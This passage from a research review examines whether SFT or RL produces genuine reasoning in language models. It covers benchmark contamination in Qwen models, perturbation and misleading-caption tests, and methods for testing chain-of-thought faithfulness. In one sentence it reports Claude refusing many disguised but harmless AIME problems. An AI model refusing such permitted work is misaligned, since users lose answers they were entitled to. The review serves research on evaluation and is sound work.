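The contrast between the older and newer competition problems is strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen the older ones. Mathematical ability doesn't explain it, since a model can't deduce the wording of a question.

The team also counted how often models gave the right answer when shown only part of the problem. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Llama answered only 1.6% correctly even with the full text. The instruction-tuned version of Llama, which is a better comparison, correctly answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones. It therefore kept about a third of its score, while Qwen kept about three quarters.

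A contaminated model can still have a low completion rate. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the shortened problems, but the version with further training completed only 5.8%. The extra training probably made the model less likely to continue a text word for word, without erasing what it had memorised.

### Rewards that should teach nothing

Contamination may explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the RL reward was random or favored the most common wrong answer. The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

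Wu and colleagues built a test that no model could have memorized. They generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of such numbers. Many answers are long decimals, so a reward for exact answers would almost always be zero. They gave partial credit instead. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

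where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 when the correct value is 100 earns about 0.75.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 expressions of five or ten steps and tested on 300 others. With correct rewards it improved steadily, and its average reward rose above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards it made no reliable progress, and with reversed rewards its performance collapsed. Llama also improved with correct rewards but never passed the best of 16 attempts by its own starting model. Qwen therefore seems to be both better at mathematics and more contaminated than Llama.

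The team suggests how a random reward could help a model retrieve a memorized answer. GRPO clips updates once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, here 20%. A token with probability 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards have no consistent effect between them. A token with probability 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping only limits decreases in its probability. Over many updates, tokens that are already likely become more so, including those in any answer the model has memorized.

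The fresh arithmetic problems do not fully isolate the effect of contamination, because they also differ from MATH-500 in the kind of problem and the form of the reward. A closer comparison would use the same random rewards and test on new competition problems.

Some of the improvement on MATH-500 comes simply from the model learning to handle the chat format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with each question in the standard chat format and 72.2% without it, so an RL run that starts with the chat format can gain about 20 points this way.

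### What contamination means for studies of Qwen2.5

Many experiments on SFT and RL start from Qwen2.5 and use MATH-500, AMC or AIME 2024. Contamination makes their absolute scores unreliable as measures of reasoning. It may also make RL without a cold start look more effective than it is, since a model that has memorised many of the answers needs little prior fine-tuning to produce its first correct ones. Recall and adaptation to the format could account for some of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's large gain on MATH-500 after RL on only eight problems, although Wu and colleagues did not test this smaller model.

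Comparisons between two training recipes are safer if both start from the same model, but one recipe might still be better at bringing out memorized answers without being better at teaching mathematics. Repeating the comparison on a second model family helps to rule this out. Limozin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for this purpose in their comparison with mixed methods.

Contamination could also explain why starting models do so well at pass@k, since a model given hundreds of attempts may recite a solution it has seen. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on Minerva, where the completion test shows almost no sign of memorized questions. The evidence for lock-in from overtraining EvoLM-4B also doesn't depend on a contaminated test, because that model's pretraining data excluded the benchmark problems.

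### Disguised competition problems

Researchers can also alter existing problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 automatic changes to the text of problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The leading commercial models mostly stayed accurate, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy averaged across the changes, and up to 100% on some of them.

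These changes include ciphers and reversed text, as *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) explains. They disguise the problem without changing the mathematics, so a model that decodes the text could still use a recalled solution. A drop in accuracy mainly shows that the model depends on the usual format. The model could fail to decode the text, split it into unfamiliar tokens or, like Claude, decline to answer, and none of these shows whether it can do the mathematics.

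Comparing the two years of AIME would help show whether a model relies on memory. If a Qwen model relies on recognizing old problems, disguising them should lower its score more on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones. If it only struggles to read disguised text, its score should drop by a similar amount on both.

Another experiment in the same study changes only the position of the problems. When given several unrelated problems to solve in one session, open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on the later ones. A long context can therefore make a model fail a problem it can normally solve.

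*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* also points out that most such benchmarks apply a change at only one strength and report a single drop in accuracy. Testing several strengths would show whether the model's accuracy falls gradually or collapses as soon as the problem differs from the familiar version. A sudden failure after a trivial change would be a reason to look for recall, though neither pattern proves it.

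### Misleading captions

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (CVPR 2026 workshop), Zhao, Shah and colleagues tested five models with misleading text. One was VLAA-Thinker, which Chen and colleagues trained with RL alone to bring out genuine reasoning. The others were SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1 and ViGoRL-Spatial. All five started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct.

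The team used five benchmarks of basic visual skills, such as counting objects and judging where they are. They left the image and question unchanged but added a caption that stated a wrong answer, chosen at random from the available options. For a question about the number of chairs, the caption might falsely say that the image shows five. The task is no harder for a person, who can look at the image and ignore the caption.

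False captions substantially reduced accuracy, and adding a warning that the caption might be wrong helped. Captions that gave the correct answer raised accuracy considerably, and such a warning then lowered it. The models' answers moved in the direction the caption suggested, which shows that they were relying on the caption and not merely confused by extra text. Closed commercial models had the same weakness to a lesser degree and often flagged the caption as misleading.

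The team also gave models an "I'm not sure" option, in case they failed only because they had to choose an answer. Accuracy tended to fall further, especially with misleading text. The drop is hard to interpret from accuracy alone because declining to answer also counts as a failure.

RL on visual mathematics had not made VLAA-Thinker any better at the basic spatial questions in these benchmarks. Without added captions, its five scores average 72.3%, compared with 72.4% for the model it started from.

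RL without SFT therefore does not guarantee that a model will check a claim against the image. However, the study's *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes VLAA-Thinker as having had SFT too, which conflicts with the account by Chen and colleagues. The comparison does not show whether models with SFT are more or less robust, because Vision-R1 and Video-R1, which had a cold start, also differ from VLAA-Thinker in their data, rewards and purpose.

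A false caption also differs from a changed rule because it tests which source a model relies on, and a model can reason soundly from a false statement. When Zhao and colleagues included correct and false captions in RL training, models were misled less often by false ones. Varied prompts in SFT had a similar effect. In both cases, the model had ignored a distinction that its training didn't require, and training that required it reduced the problem. Zhao and colleagues also interfered with the models' traces, and found that a correct answer sometimes followed a trace that supported a different one.

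### Separating recall from other causes

When accuracy falls after a change to the problem, the model may have recalled an old solution, but the new problem may also be harder or its format unfamiliar. Two changes to the card game help distinguish these explanations. Making face cards worth 5 changes the rule without introducing larger numbers, while dealing a card worth 14 or more makes the arithmetic harder without changing what the face cards mean. If only the first change lowers accuracy, the model is probably not using the new rule, whereas if only the second does, it needs better arithmetic.

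Scoring wrong answers by the old rule also helps. When J is 11 and K is 13, an answer of 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 is what a recalled solution would produce, whereas an equation that uses 11 and 13 but comes to 26 shows that the model followed the new rule but failed to find a solution. A plain accuracy score counts both as the same error. Lin and colleagues measured how often answers followed the new instructions, whether or not they were correct, and found that this share fell rapidly as SFT continued.

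To attribute the drop to SFT, researchers need to test the starting model and a model trained only with RL on the same altered problems. If the starting model does just as badly, SFT did not cause the weakness. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, the shared starting checkpoint chose 80.8% of actions correctly under the new rule, so the later drop must come from the additional SFT.

Success is also ambiguous, since a model trained on many versions of a problem may solve a new one because it resembles a version it knows. Lin and colleagues' varied prompts included face cards worth 7, 8 and 9, so doing well when they are all worth 7 is weaker evidence of reasoning than doing well when they are worth 5. Newly generated problems rule out recall of a particular answer, but not recall of a procedure that works for all problems of that type.

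A stricter test would change something that stayed fixed throughout training. Both card-game studies always asked for 24. A new problem could ask for 20 from J, K, 2 and 2, with face cards still worth 10. The solution, 10 + 10 + 2 − 2, requires no larger numbers or new card values. A model should manage this if it has learned to search for combinations, but not if it has only learned which ones make 24. Success would show that the model can adapt its solution, but not whether it used the reasoning it wrote down.

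## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model can solve altered problems and still write a trace that has little to do with how it reached the answer, so researchers have to examine the trace itself. Counting words such as "wait" is the easiest way to do this but the least informative.

### Counting reflective words

In *SFT or RL?*, Chen and colleagues counted four expressions ("alternatively", "double-check", "I should check" and "wait") in the output of their RL-only models as training went on. They called these expressions "authentic" aha moments because the models had not copied DeepSeek-R1's traces, and called the ones learned through SFT "pseudo". They found that models that used these expressions more often did not necessarily score higher.

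The label "authentic" describes how a model was trained, so it doesn't show whether the model checks anything after writing "wait". RL also may not be the source of such expressions. In the team's case study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes "re-evaluate" before any RL and then reaches a wrong answer.

Text-only models show the same thing. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before that training. One reply has the stage direction "awkward silence" before "Wait, I'm overthinking", which looks like something from a web forum.

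Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their keyword list because it produced too many false positives. Stricter phrases caused errors too. In one solution, "check again" meant testing a larger number as the next step of a search, not rechecking earlier work. GPT-4o-mini made different mistakes when it judged the responses, so the team combined the two methods.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. In a test of whether this helped, with 100 responses sampled per question, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without on nearly half the questions. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly, which would lower the accuracy of responses with reflection. It could also help the model explore during training.

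Raw counts of words like "wait" also rise as answers get longer. R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model's. Some growth in length may come from GRPO, which in its original form divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training favors longer wrong answers, which have more room for "wait".

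A model can also check its work without any of these words. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted the conversational tone.

### Where "wait" comes from

If RL taught models to write "wait", models trained with RL alone should start using the word. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked this across 120 models and checkpoints. They looked at 18 RL-only runs from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Median accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the models still used the word less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

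By contrast, SFT on reasoning traces introduced the word in 13 of the 14 models whose base versions lacked it, with a median of 3.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. The other model began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the word became common during mid-training, a late part of pretraining that included reasoning traces.

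These results support half of what Chen and colleagues claimed, that models pick up the word "wait" mainly by imitation. But models trained with RL alone can improve greatly without using the word, so its absence is not evidence against a model's reasoning. An RL-trained model that does use it may have learned it in pretraining.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether RL can remove a copied habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. RL had also shortened the answers, partly because many had exceeded the length limit and received no reward. But the word disappeared just as completely with the limit raised from 3,072 tokens to 8,192.

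This is direct evidence that SFT does not necessarily lock in a style. Two runs of the same GRPO recipe without the SFT ended at about 74%, so the copied habit did not worsen the final result either, assuming the runs are otherwise comparable. However, 512 traces is a small amount of SFT. In OLMo-3's ordinary training sequence, which uses far more, RL left the frequency of "wait" almost unchanged (3.9 before and 4.5 after).

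Using another model to count real revisions, instead of counting words, introduces its own errors. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after RL without SFT. The experts' labels showed the share of revisions rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One AI judge's labels showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9% on the same sentences, while a second judge's labels roughly matched the experts'.

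### Changing a finished trace

Changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes is more informative. Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 6 pens and gives 2 pens away. A model asked how many pens are left writes "17 × 6 = 102", then "102 − 2 = 100". A researcher changes 102 to 112 and lets the model continue. If it writes "112 − 2 = 110" and answers 110, the answer depends on the trace.

If the answer is still 100, the reason could be any of the following:

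- The model writes "wait, 17 × 6 is 102" and continues correctly, so it must have read the trace.
- It writes "112 − 2 = 100". It may have corrected the error silently, or it may have known the answer before it began writing.
- It writes "112 − 2 = 110" and then answers 100, contradicting its own trace.

A test that records only whether the answer changed counts all of these cases as evidence that the model does not use its trace, even the case in which it processed the trace most closely.

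A changed answer can also mislead. If the researcher changes the last line to "so 110 pens are left", the model may answer 110 by copying that number, without using the earlier steps.

The standard versions of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. In a separate experiment, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued the trace from there. The two middle columns below give the "area over the curve", which is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the team intervened.

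| Test | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without and with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 / 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 / 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 / 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 / 96 |

The same model relied on its trace for algebra but hardly used it for easy science questions, so faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. A model doesn't much need a trace for questions it can answer without one, which may also be why larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks. A model can also rely on its trace without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

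Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways in which a trace could help without its content mattering. Writing more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers, so they replaced the trace with rows of dots, but accuracy did not improve. The exact wording might also carry information that people can't see, so they had another model paraphrase the beginning of the trace and let the model being tested continue from there. Performance stayed about the same as with the original wording.

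Those traces had four sentences on average, and modern reasoning models write far longer ones. Much of a long trace comes after the answer is fixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes research in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. Cutting off the last part is therefore a weak test, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the earlier steps affected it.

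*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) ran both kinds of test on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Removing the end of a trace disrupted these models less than inserting a wrong final value, which they often copied into the answer. So models that learned to reason by imitation do use the conclusions in their traces, though perhaps only by copying them. When removing the end of a trace left the answer unchanged, the test could not show whether the model had memorized the answer or worked out the missing part internally.

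Measuring probabilities gives a finer result than waiting for the answer to change. *LIFT* (2025) defines the effect of cutting a trace before step i as

log p(answer | question, whole trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the whole trace and 0.3 without the later steps, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. The measure detects this drop even if the answer is still the most likely one.

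### Whether a model notices an error

Kou and colleagues tested whether a model writes "wait" and similar words in response to errors. They gave the model the opening steps of a solution, either all correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether such a word appeared within the next two sentences. If the model is only copying a mannerism, these words should be about equally common in both cases.

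They measured the difference with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of faulty openings followed by the word) − z(share of correct openings followed by it)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of zero means the word is equally common after faulty and correct openings. OLMo-3's base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of faulty openings and 19.9% of correct ones, a d′ of 0.77. After RL without SFT, the shares were 73.7% and 25.4%, a d′ of 1.29. The researchers had predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors during RL, but the connection grew stronger. The model also wrote "wait" more often after correct openings.

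OLMo-3's developers trained two versions from the same base model, one with RL alone and the other with SFT, preference tuning and then RL, so the two can be compared directly. The figures here include all revision words, not just "wait".

| Version with 7 billion parameters | d′ before RL | d′ after RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| SFT and preference tuning, then RL | 0.82 | 1.02 |

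Before RL, the version trained with SFT first was more sensitive to errors than the base model. After RL, it was about as sensitive as the RL-only version, whose 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 1.24, so RL increased sensitivity less after SFT. These results are evidence against the view that SFT teaches a model only to imitate the look of reasoning, since that would have made the SFT version less sensitive.

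This is the best available evidence on copied style in SFT and RL versions of one model, but it has limits. The base model had already seen reasoning traces in mid-training, so neither version was free of imitation. The errors were all arithmetic, and a model that notices an error may not correct it. At 32 billion parameters, Kou and colleagues had only the version with SFT, and its d′ fell slightly during RL, from 0.97 to 0.86.

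### Whether RL makes traces more faithful

Several studies report that answers depend less on the trace after RL. If RL brought out real reasoning and SFT only its appearance, answers should depend more on the trace after RL.

*RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a different conclusion. It requires the trace and the answer to support the same position, and checks whether the insertion changes that position in the trace, the answer or both. A model that openly rejects the inserted argument can still count as faithful, but one that silently returns to its original answer does not. This resolves much of the ambiguity in the pens example. Models trained with SFT alone were faithful in about 60% of cases, those trained with RL alone in about 59%, and those trained with SFT followed by RL in 46%. In a second comparison, which had no RL-only model, the figures were 61% for SFT and 51%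 for SFT followed by RL.

Zhao and colleagues tested vision-language models with misleading captions and measured how often a trace was both correct and consistent with the answer. This share generally fell during RL. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites another study in which ordinary RL with checkable answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy.

The rewards are a plausible explanation. GRPO rewards the final answer, so it also reinforces traces that contradict the answer when that answer is correct. In SFT, the teacher's answer nearly always agrees with the trace before it, so the student learns to make the two agree. But the student can do this by copying the trace's conclusion, so agreement is weak evidence that the earlier steps affect the answer.

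If this explanation is right, changing the reward should help. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded correct answers only if the trace supported them, traces and answers stayed more consistent. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) instead changed how RL updates the model. They distinguish information that reaches the answer through the trace from information that reaches it directly from the prompt. By their measures, methods such as masking the model's attention during updates made the answer rely more on information that came through the trace.

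Other results are less favorable to SFT. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites an account in which distilled models mostly retrieve an answer from memory and then write a plausible justification. Hu and colleagues conclude in their survey that reasoning models are more faithful than the models they started from, but still far from fully faithful. The studies measure different things, and many compare models that differ in more than whether they had SFT or RL. They don't support treating RL-only traces as the genuine ones, nor do they show that SFT makes traces faithful.

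Some of the disagreement comes from tests that plant a hint in the prompt. These tests count a trace as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the trace never mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this is too strict, because a trace can leave out the hint and still contribute to the answer. The study replaces each trace that failed a hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the trace, even though the trace is incomplete as an explanation.

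### Training on bad traces

Researchers can also damage the traces before SFT and measure how much worse the student model performs. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that students learned nearly as well from solutions with wrong answers, or from traces with the reflective keywords removed. Performance fell much more when the structure was broken, for example by shuffling the steps. They conclude that the content of individual steps has little effect.

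That conclusion is too broad for wrong answers. A long solution can be correct in nearly every step and still end in a wrong answer, so students may have been learning from mostly sound reasoning. The result does fit the Countdown experiments, in which a model learned how to search from solutions that failed. Word counts also look even less useful, since removing the words hardly affected what students learned. Shuffling the traces harmed learning even though it kept the same sentences, which suggests that students pick up more than a vocabulary.

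Yu and colleagues describe more extreme results in their survey. In one study, ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning substantially. Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, so SFT must mostly have prompted the model to use abilities it already had. In another study, student models sometimes learned better from traces paraphrased by a language model than from human-written ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors, perhaps because the wording of the paraphrases was closer to the students' own.

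Errors in a trace written in ordinary language are hard to measure exactly, so *Beyond Semantics* (2025) uses mazes. Its traces record the steps of A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore, with the length of the path to each one and an estimate of the remaining distance. A program can check every line. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 50,000 mazes with correct traces. They repeated this with the same mazes and solutions, but paired each maze with the trace from a different one. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved and the percentage of valid traces on five sets of test mazes, each made with a different algorithm.

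| Training traces | Result | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Mazes solved | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Correct | Valid traces | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Swapped | Mazes solved | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |
| Swapped | Valid traces | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 98% of the mazes in the first two sets. Even the model trained on correct traces solved at least 19.7% of the mazes in the fourth set without writing a valid trace. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the reasoning before it was valid.

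But correct traces gave better results on every set. The difference was two points or less on the first two sets and 23 points on the third, so correct traces seem to have helped most on mazes less like the ones in training.

### Whether traces are reasoning at all

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) concludes from the maze experiments that people should not interpret traces as a model's reasoning, however it was trained. Besides the success of swapped traces, it cites an experiment that varied the proportion of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and fell only when the two were mixed. The position paper suggests that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the traces mean. It adds that RL usually rewards only the answer, so nothing in training pushes the trace to mean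 what it appears to mean.

This argument applies to RL-only models as much as to distilled ones. If it is right, the distinction *SFT or RL?* draws between "pseudo" and "authentic" reasoning makes no sense for either.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from models trained on swapped traces to all other models. A trace about a different maze doesn't help solve this one, so a model trained on such traces has to learn to ignore them, while a model trained on correct traces has no reason to. The dip in the middle fits this explanation equally well, because a model can neither rely on its trace nor safely ignore it when only some traces are relevant. Researchers could decide between the two explanations by inserting errors into both models' traces. If only the model trained on correct traces follows the errors, the traces play different roles in the two models.

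Results from ordinary language models also count against the broad claim, because in these cases the content of the trace made a difference. Dots did not raise accuracy in the experiments of Lanham and colleagues. Meaningless placeholders did not prepare Llama for RL in Countdown, even though they formed a consistent pattern. Mistakes inserted into the trace often changed the answers to algebra problems.

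A fluent, convincing reasoning trace doesn't show how the model found its answer, even if RL produced the trace. Researchers have to establish separately, for each model and kind of task, whether the written reasoning produces the answer.

### Finding the steps that matter

The model would never have written the inserted errors itself, so we may learn little about its normal behavior from its reaction to them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and its follow-up use the model's own alternatives instead. *Thought Anchors* has the model regenerate one sentence in a trace and everything after it many times, then compares the final answers. A sentence is important if the answers change when the model replaces it with one that has a different meaning.

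The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Suppose the model answers 100 in 80% of runs that keep the original sentence, and in 50% of those that replace it, with 110 as the only other answer. The importance is then

0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama, sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. Both models had learned to write reasoning traces through SFT, so some of the planning and hesitation they copied was more than a style.

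The low score for calculations may understate their importance. If a model resamples "17 × 6 = 102", it will write 102 again almost every time. There are then few real alternatives to compare, so the step may get a low score even though a wrong result would have ruined the answer. Planning sentences vary more, so their effect is easier to detect. Resampling shows where a solution could have gone another way, but inserting errors is a better test of which results it depends on.

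A model can also restate an idea after its removal. If "first count the pens" is removed from one sentence, the model may write much the same thing two sentences later, and the original will look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how many times researchers have to intervene to keep an idea from returning. It then recalculates importance using only traces in which the idea never appears.

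### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes, can show what the model has worked out but not yet written. Hu and colleagues report that simple classifiers trained on activations in certain layers can predict whether an answer is correct, and that this information is closely related to when a model reflects. Researchers have also found directions in the activations that control reflection and backtracking, and the direction for backtracking already exists in base models. This suggests that later training mostly teaches a model when to backtrack, which is consistent with the finding that some base models wrote "wait" before any RL.

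Hu and colleagues also describe a study that traced the components responsible for reasoning. SFT and distillation activated a group of new attention heads, while GRPO activated far fewer. If SFT changed only the style of an answer, we would not expect it to activate new components for reasoning.

Finding information in the activations does not prove that the model uses it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) therefore combines two methods. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. This shows which answer the model favors at each step of its trace. The study then removes the direction that stands for the answer:

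h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Here h is the layer's activations, d is the answer's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. If the model's answer then changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, that direction affects the output.

Setting α = 1 removes the component along d. The study also tries 3, 5 and 10 and reports whichever strength changes the answer's probability most. At α = 10, the component along d is reversed and nine times its original size, so a change may come from disrupting the model in general. One of the layers tested is 97% of the way through the model, where removing the answer's direction will often change the output however the model reached the answer.

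A model that favors the right answer early may still be reasoning, because it can guess first and then use the trace to check the guess. The trace is unnecessary only if the model would have given the same answer without it, so researchers still have to change or remove the trace to find out. The study compares distilled models with versions that share the same architecture, which rules out some other differences. But the training combines SFT, RL and distillation, a limitation noted in the paper, so the comparison can't show which of them caused a difference.

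### What each test can establish

The three columns on the right correspond to the three meanings of imitated reasoning: copied style, recalled solutions, and traces that play no part in the answer. Recall is the hardest to detect with these methods, because a model can depend on every line of a memorized solution. Changing the problem is still the better test for recall.

| Test | Copied style | Recalled solution | Trace that plays no part |
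|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reflective words | Shows which words the model uses, but not whether it checks anything | No evidence | No evidence |
| Inserting an error and watching for "wait" | Distinguishes an empty habit from a reaction to errors | Weak, since a model may notice a departure from a memorized solution | Shows that the model reads its trace, but not that the answer depends on it |
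| Inserting an error and watching the answer | No evidence | An unchanged answer could mean recall or correction | A changed answer shows dependence, perhaps only on the last line |
| Cutting the trace short | No evidence | An unchanged answer could mean recall or unwritten computation | Shows how much of the trace the answer needs |
| Paraphrasing the trace | Shows whether the exact wording matters | No evidence | Rules out information hidden in the wording, but not a trace the model ignores |
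| Training on corrupted traces | Shows what a student can learn without valid content | Weak, unless the test problems are new | Shows that a model can do without a valid trace, but not that other models do |
| Resampling sentences | Shows whether copied planning or doubt affects the answer | No evidence | Finds sentences that change the answer, but can miss calculations that never vary |
| Reading and changing activations | Can link written reflection to what the model has computed | An early answer could mean recall or fast computation | Needs a separate test in which the trace itself changes |
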